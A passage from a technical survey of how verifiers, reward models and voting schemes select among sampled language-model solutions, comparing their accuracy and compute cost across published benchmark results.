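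This verifier's pairwise accuracy would be 97% on the easier problem and 98% on the hard one, but its few errors are all at the top of the ranking.

Other verifiers are most reliable at their highest scores. Iyengar proves that, with a finite set of possible scores, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest score as N grows. If only correct solutions get that score, accuracy approaches 100%. Choosing the highest-scoring solution can therefore do better or worse than choosing at random among accepted solutions, and average error rates don't show which.

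Choosing the solution with the highest score from Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weaker verifiers, was more accurate than using accept-or-reject verdicts from language models on MATH500 but less accurate on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH500, Weaver reached 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, while the verdicts gave about 81%. On GPQA, Weaver reached only about 43%, while a single verdict per solution gave 46% to 49%.

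A system can also apply a cutoff and choose at random among the solutions above it. The best cutoff depends on the number of samples. Iyengar tested this on a software agent's recorded attempts to fix real programming issues from SWE-bench Verified, with a language model scoring each fix. With only one attempt, a cutoff of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes when there was no other attempt to use. With four or more attempts, a strict cutoff worked better. With 2 to 16 attempts, returning the highest-scoring fix beat every cutoff he tried, so errors among the top-scoring fixes had not yet become a serious problem.

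### Accuracy that falls as N grows

In the first work on trained verifiers, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K with a 6-billion-parameter verifier improved as N rose to 400 solutions per problem, then declined. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Their verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, so the largest searches probably also found kinds of mistakes that were rare in its training data.

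That result is from 2021, but verifiers tested in 2026 show the same pattern. Zhang, Fu and colleagues, in *AgentV-RL*, report best-of-N accuracy at three values of N. Here are six of the verifiers:

| Verifier | GSM8K, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 | MATH500, N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1, a PRM | 70.0% | 66.3% | 62.5% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, a preference-trained ORM | 77.9% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 46.6% |
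| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, a preference-trained ORM | 87.5% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a preference-trained ORM | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a PRM | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.4% | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| AgentV-RL, with 4 billion parameters | 93.0% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |

Choosing solutions at random would give the same accuracy at every N. The steady decline for EurusPRM-Stage1 therefore means that the higher its top score, the less likely the solution is to be correct.

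In the full results, 5 of the 17 verifiers lost more than a point of accuracy on GSM8K between N = 32 and N = 128, and all five were among the eight least accurate at N = 32. The strongest verifiers stayed about the same on GSM8K and gained on MATH500, where accuracy had more room to improve. Accuracy rose with one of the two PRMs and fell with the other, so the type of verifier doesn't determine whether accuracy falls.

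The paper gives no error bars, so small changes in these results mean little. GRM-Gemma-2B's score fell steadily on GSM8K but rose and then fell on MATH500, ending one point higher than it started. EurusPRM-Stage1's score on AIME 2024 even rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, but that is only two more problems out of 30. Its scores on GSM8K and MATH500 fell at each step, by 7.5 and 5 points in total, so those losses are harder to dismiss.

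### When repeated checks help

Zhang and colleagues average repeated checks, which reduces random error but not mistakes the checks have in common. Other systems accept a solution if it passes most of its checks.

Iyengar analyses this second method. Let q be the chance that one check accepts a particular solution. As the number of checks grows, the majority ends up accepting every solution with q above 50% and rejecting every solution with q below 50%. Adding checks therefore filters out a wrong solution that one check in ten accepts, but makes a wrong solution that three in four accept certain to pass.

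In his first example, 40% of the samples are correct. Of these, 90% pass every check and 10% fail every check, so repeating the check doesn't change the share accepted. Of the wrong samples, 60% pass a check 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. A single check therefore accepts 47% of wrong samples, while the majority of a very large number of checks accepts 60%. The ceiling, which is the share of accepted samples that are correct, falls from 56.1% with a single check to 50.0% with the majority.

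The second example has the same wrong solutions, but each correct solution passes a check 60% of the time. Repeated checks now raise the share of correct solutions accepted from 60% to 100%. The ceiling rises from 46.0% to 52.6%, even though the verifier also accepts more wrong solutions.

Extra checks raise the ceiling if they increase T by a larger factor than F. In the first example, F grows by a factor of 1.28 and T doesn't change. In the second, F grows by the same factor, but T grows by a factor of 1.67.

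Averaging the checks and returning the solution with the highest average can have the opposite effect. With unlimited checks, a solution's average score approaches q. If N is also very large, the limits are:

| | One check, random accepted solution | Unlimited checks, majority vote | Unlimited checks, highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 56.1% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Second example | 46.0% | 52.6% | 0% |

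In the first example, most correct solutions have an average of 1 and no wrong solution averages more than 0.75, so a correct solution always has the highest average. In the second, correct solutions average 0.6 and many wrong ones average 0.75, so a wrong one always does. Which method works better depends on whether the wrong solutions that usually pass have higher averages than the correct ones. A developer can find that out only by testing the verifier on solutions already known to be right or wrong.

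Real verifiers also gave mixed results. Iyengar used recorded verdicts from eight language models on solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, picking one of the eight at random for each check. He compared one check with the majority of nine:

| | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct solutions accepted | Up from 93.1% to 95.5% | Up by a factor of 1.07 |
| Share of wrong solutions accepted | Up from 50.7% to 53.4% | Down by a quarter |
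| Change in accuracy | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points at N = 4, +3.3 at N = 16, +4.8 at N = 64 |

On MATH500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight models, so the nine checks mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, the models' mistakes varied more, and the extra checks removed many of them.

These checks came from eight different models. Repeated checks by one model probably share more of their mistakes, so they may help less. Even so, Zhang, Fu and colleagues found that checking each solution several times improved AgentV-RL's best-of-N accuracy.

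### Weighting votes by score

Another remedy is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

As N grows, an answer's total becomes proportional to its share of the samples multiplied by its average score. In the hard problem above, 5% of samples are correct. If their average score is 0.9, the product is 0.045. The overrated 2% can reach at most 0.02, and only if they all give the same answer and score 1. They would ruin best-of-N at N = 128 but couldn't win a weighted vote.

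Weighted voting has a different weakness, because a common wrong answer can win despite low scores. Suppose 20% of samples on the same problem share a wrong answer and score only 0.3 on average. The product is 0.06, which is enough to beat the correct answer. Drawing more samples makes this result more certain.

The kennel problem is a small example of the weakness. The good verifier gives the one correct solution a score of 0.91. It gives the two solutions whose answer is 56 scores of 0.62 and 0.58, which add up to 1.20. Best-of-5 therefore returns the right answer, but a weighted vote returns 56.

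If the scores are uninformative, a weighted vote is little better than a plain majority vote, whose accuracy can level off early. In Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 competition-style problems, its accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

One compromise is to let only the highest-scoring solutions vote. This excludes most of the common mistakes if they score poorly, and it prevents one overrated solution from deciding the result. Cobbe and colleagues found that the best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200. The number may have grown because larger samples contain more overrated solutions, but the share of solutions that voted fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

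### Comparing candidates side by side

The verifiers described so far score one solution at a time. A model that reads several solutions together can find where they disagree and concentrate on those steps. This is similar to how a reference solution helped Gemini write better training checks, except that nobody knows in advance which solution is right.

In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) gave a reasoning model short summaries of up to 16 solutions and asked it to group them by final answer, look for errors and choose the best one. The model needed no special training.

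The test set had 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem. It also did the selecting in the last three rows below:

| Selection method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 85.2% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome-based reward model | 66.8% |
| Written checks of one solution at a time | 69.1% |
| GenSelect | 72.1% |
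| GenSelect repeated eight times, with a vote | 73.4% |

The reward model did worse than a plain vote despite its 72 billion parameters. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its training data and QwQ's solutions. They also say that using its scores to weight a vote worked better than picking the solution it scored highest. Even so, weighting doesn't seem to have made up for the poor scores.

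GenSelect beat one-at-a-time checking by 3 points, or about eight problems. Comparing solutions may explain the whole gain, but GenSelect, unlike the one-at-a-time checker, also had information about which answers were popular, because it processed several solutions and grouped them by answer. The paper doesn't report a weighted vote using scores from the written checks, which would have been a fairer comparison because it also combines popularity with checking.

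Even the best version recovered only 5 of the 16.8 points between the majority vote and the oracle. On many problems, the samples included a correct solution that GenSelect did not choose. Comparing solutions side by side doesn't help if the model judges a wrong argument to be stronger than the right one.

Context length also limits how many solutions the model can compare at once. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning, so sets that don't fit in one prompt require a knockout tournament. For 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four groups of 16 and then compares the four winners, which takes five comparisons in two rounds. Comparing two at a time would take 63 comparisons in six rounds. Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so larger groups need fewer comparisons with little or no loss of accuracy.

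A tournament is still risky when correct solutions are rare. If only one of the 64 solutions is correct, it has to win both rounds. With an 80% chance of winning each round, it would be selected 64% of the time.

Toshniwal and colleagues also tested whether selection was worth more than extra solutions. They compared a majority vote over 2N solutions with N solutions followed by N runs of GenSelect:

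| N | QwQ-32B, vote only | QwQ-32B, GenSelect | DeepSeek-R1-0528, vote only | DeepSeek-R1-0528, GenSelect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.4% | 69.5% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 66.8% | 69.5% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 16 | 68.0% | 71.9% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

GenSelect did better in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, with the smallest number of samples, where the difference was one problem. The comparison counts each GenSelect run as one solution, but the two may differ in how much text a model reads and writes. GenSelect also takes longer because it can't start until the solutions are finished.

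## When a cheap score is the better use of computation

In most of the comparisons so far, every verifier chose from the same number of solutions. This favours written checks because it ignores the computation needed to write them. The best argument for an ORM is that the same computation could be used to generate and score many more solutions, and a vote over those, weighted by the ORM's scores, may be more accurate than careful checks of a few.

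### What a written check costs

Zhang, Fu and colleagues report the cost of checking one solution with AgentV-RL and with the text-only model it started from. The last column multiplies the tokens by the 128 solutions in their largest test:

| Verifier | Tokens written per solution | Time | Tokens for 128 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 2,560 | 119 seconds | 0.33 million |
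| AgentV-RL | 8,349 | 323 seconds | 1.07 million |

The times can't be multiplied in the same way. They come from a GPU that was processing checks in batches of 128, so checking 128 solutions should take minutes, not the 11 hours you get by multiplying 323 seconds by 128.

AgentV-RL's lead over the text-only model shrinks when both use a similar number of tokens. On MATH500, it led by 6.6 points when each model checked 128 solutions. But the tokens the text-only model uses to check 128 solutions are enough for AgentV-RL to check only about 40. When AgentV-RL checks 32 solutions and the text-only model checks 128, the lead falls to 1.4 points. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, AgentV-RL still leads by 10 points in the same comparison, though that is only three problems. The paper gives no results for self-consistency, so it isn't clear whether either verifier was worth the extra computation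 compared with a plain vote.

An ORM uses computation to read each solution, even though it writes nothing. A model with P parameters performs roughly 2P operations for every token it reads or writes. If solutions average 500 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter ORM performs about as many operations reading a solution as AgentV-RL's 4-billion-parameter model does writing its whole check. The ORM would finish much sooner, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. An ORM has to be small to save operations as well as time.

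### Counting solving and checking together

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared written checks with self-consistency at equal total computation. In their experiments, the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, both solves the problems and checks the solutions. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

C = S(1 + λV)

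where one unit is the cost of writing a solution. Self-consistency has no checks, so V is 0 and the cost is S. For verifiers trained to write checks, the researchers set λ to 2, based on limits of 2,048 tokens per check and 1,024 per solution rather than on measured lengths. A solution with 32 checks then costs 65 units. A budget of 260 units pays for a vote over 260 solutions or for four solutions with 32 checks each.

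This formula ignores the computation used for reading, which can make a large difference. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares a verifier with a vote on GPQA. The verifier used as much computation as about 8 voting samples when only the tokens that models wrote were counted, and as much as 19 when the tokens they read were included.

The formula also assumes that the solver and the verifier are the same size. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates the total as

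C = 2(T(written) + T(prompt)) × ΣP

where T is a number of tokens and ΣP adds up the parameters of the generator and its verifiers. One of its settings uses verifiers with only 19 million parameters, which add very little to the cost of a generator with billions.

### When written checks overtake a vote

Singhi and colleagues first tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, using a copy of the model trained on GPT-4o's checks to verify the solutions. With 32 written checks per solution, the verifier matched the accuracy of self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But when they included the computation for the checks, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy.

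Other models and problems gave similar results:

| Model | Problems | Computation to match the vote | Computation for the gain shown | Gain over the vote's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained verifier | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained verifier | GPQA | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |
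| QwQ-32B, untrained verifier | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |

As the computation budget grows, written checks eventually outperform voting because voting stops improving. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions. With 128 times the budget for those solutions, the model can generate about 250 solutions with 32 checks each.

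Most of the gains are small. If the 2.5% gain on AIME 2025 is in percentage points, it is less than one of the 30 problems. The two larger models needed the smallest increase in computation to match the vote, perhaps because better models write more useful checks. But length limits might also explain this, since the larger models' checks had the same limit as their solutions, while the smaller models' checks could be twice as long.

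The benefit of written checks depended more clearly on difficulty. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, they improved on the vote by up to 30% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 40% to 52%. They helped less on the easiest level.

The researchers also worked out how best to divide a compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, a system should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

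In these experiments, Singhi and colleagues compared written checks with a vote, not with an ORM, and used the checks only for best-of-N selection. If they had used the checks to weight a vote, the weighted vote might have begun to beat the plain vote at a lower compute budget.

### Adding a cheap score to a vote

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using a scorer that generates no text. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of right and wrong solutions with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its scores reflect correctness rather than human preferences. The solver, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, generates long reasoning and then a write-up of its solution. The scorer is given only the write-up, because including the reasoning made its choices worse.

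The researchers combined the scores with self-consistency in two ways. One is the weighted vote. The other, called pessimistic verification, averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty if few solutions support it. It returns the answer with the highest value of

average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

where n is the number of solutions that reach the answer, and α is 0.5 in their main experiments. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that appears once and 0.16 for one that appears ten times. If scores run from 0 to 1, a single overrated solution can rarely overcome that difference.

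In the kennel problem, with the good verifier's scores, the answer 147 gets 0.91 − 0.40 = 0.51 and 56 gets 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33. Pessimistic verification therefore returns 147, the right answer, while the weighted vote returned 56.

With 32 solutions per problem, the results were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
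| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 by score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing answers by score alone did worse than a plain vote on three of the four benchmarks. Combining the score with a vote did better than the plain vote on all four, including GPQA, although the scorer was trained only on mathematics. These results support using a low-compute ORM to adjust a vote rather than replace it.

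Writing 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took about 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring them added 2%. Montgomery and colleagues compared this with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 76 times as many as scoring. Much of that gap comes from model size, since Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a small verifier that writes out its checks would have done.

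Heimdall's verdicts also went through pessimistic verification, so both methods used a vote. On AIME 2025, the one-pass score did better at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, and Heimdall did better above it when it wrote two checks per solution, its best setting. At that threshold, a system can score about 34 solutions or write two checks for each of eight or nine. With only one check per solution, Heimdall never overtook the one-pass score, even with 128 solutions.

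One-pass scoring did better than Heimdall for budgets up to 22.5 minutes on a single H100 GPU. The paper's best-known result, a lead of 15.3 points, comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, that is enough time to write 16 solutions and score them in one pass, but only enough to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice. Heimdall had no other solution to choose, so the lead is essentially the advantage of 16 attempts over one. At 15.7 minutes, about enough for Heimdall to check four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

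These limits depend on the hardware as well as the models. A company with many GPUs could run the checks in parallel and get an answer much sooner, though the total number of operations would be the same.

### Do falling costs favour written checks?

A defender of written checks could reply that computation keeps getting cheaper and that hard problems justify the expense.

Cheaper computation lowers the cost of both solutions and checks, so it doesn't change which method is more accurate for a given number of operations. But the same amount of money buys more operations. Once there is enough money to generate more solutions than are useful for voting, checks become a good way to spend the remainder.

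The comparison would change if checking took less computation. In the tests by Singhi and colleagues, a verifier usually needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama verifier reduced the computation it needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16. If four checks, each as long as the solution, were eventually enough, a checked solution would take 5 units of computation instead of 65. But scorers and solvers are likely to improve too, and any verifier can add less when the solver is usually right.

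The argument from hard problems has more support. Written checks almost doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, where the vote did poorly, but this took 256 times as much computation. A developer with that much computation could instead use Llama-3.3-70B to solve the problems, which takes about nine times as much computation per token. That might have improved accuracy more, but Singhi and colleagues did not test it.

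### Common answers, rare answers and proofs

A majority vote works well when the most common answer is usually correct, and a small scorer can correct some of the exceptions with little extra computation. In that case, writing out a check of every solution is hard to justify until sampling more solutions stops improving the vote's accuracy.

Written checks help more when the correct answer is rare. In the earlier weighted-vote example, 5% of the solutions were correct, but they lost to a wrong answer that 20% of the solutions gave, with an average score of 0.3. If a written check lowered that average to 0.1, the correct answer would win.

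But the checks take a lot of computation in this case, because the system needs many solutions before it is likely to have a correct one. If 5% of solutions are correct, it needs 45 samples for a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. Checking each sample 32 times raises the total computation from 45 units to 2,925.

Proofs have no final answer to vote on, so self-consistency is not an option. An ORM trained on expert grades could still score them, but the fixed-budget experiments described here don't test that. Even *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* makes its comparison on GPQA, because votes are easy to count when every answer is a letter. Its verifier either certifies an answer or declines to give one, and it certified answers to between 33% and 37% of the questions. Voting over 8 samples, and answering only when enough of them agreed, covered 35 of 100 questions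 and got 29 right. The data did not show that either method was better, or that they were equally good.

For proofs, the main reason to spend compute on written checks is that a vote can't replace them. How the checks compare with one-pass scores given the same compute is still an open question.

### Scoring first and checking afterwards

A system can combine both methods through staged checking, where a score that takes little compute ranks all the solutions and a check that takes more decides among the best. If an ORM passed only 8 of 128 solutions to AgentV-RL, the checks would take about 67,000 tokens instead of 1.07 million for all 128.

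In the kennel problem, even the bad verifier would work as a filter if it kept two solutions. Its top two are 21 and 147, and a written check could show that 21 kilograms is the food for only one day. If the verifier kept only its top solution, 21, no later check could recover the right answer, 147.

The main weakness of staged checking is that the filter can remove every correct solution before the written check runs. If the filter keeps a correct solution for 80% of problems, and the written check then chooses correctly 90% of the time, the system succeeds on only 72%. Even a filter that keeps most candidates can remove a correct one, because CodeScaler sometimes gave a correct program the lowest score in its group.

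The loss matters less if the system can write more solutions. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out when a solution is worth checking. Let h(r) be the chance that a solution with score r is correct, g the cost of writing and scoring a solution, and c the cost of checking one. The cheapest way to find a correct solution is to check only those for which h(r) is above a threshold τ, where

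c × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × g

R is the score of a random solution. The expected total cost is then c/τ.

Suppose that writing and scoring a solution takes 1 unit of computation and checking it takes 10. A fifth of solutions get a high score, and 30% of those are correct. The rest get a low score, and 2% of those are correct. The threshold is then a 20% chance of being correct, so the system should check only the high-scoring solutions. It uses an average of 50 units to find each correct solution this way, compared with about 145 if it checks everything. The rule discards about a fifth of all correct solutions, but finding replacements takes less computation than checking the low-scoring solutions to recover them.

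In practice, a system doesn't know h in advance. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose a method that works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round adds new solutions, ranks them with any earlier ones still unchecked, and checks the best. A correct solution with a low score stays in the pool, so the system may check it later.

The method always found a correct solution when tested on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and on programming problems. The tests included only problems for which at least one sampled solution was correct. A fixed rule, which writes and checks the same number of solutions for every problem, succeeded in only 74.4% of trials in mathematics and 88% in programming when using the same average amount of computation. To succeed every time, it needed 2.9 times as much computation in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming.

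Those results depend on a final check that makes no mistakes. The experiments used reference answers and hidden tests, whereas a written check may accept a wrong solution, which would end the search. The theory also assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, and this assumption fails for a verifier that gives its highest scores to wrong solutions.

The order of the stages can also change. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) studies filtering programs with quick execution checks in combination with ranking them with an ORM. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues) uses a single generative verifier that can switch between fast and slow checking.

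*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measures how imperfect verifiers affect a related system, in which a small model answers each question and a verifier either accepts the answer or sends the question to a more expensive model. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 42% of the small model's wrong answers. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it sent 46% of all questions to the expensive model, although the small model had got only 39% wrong.
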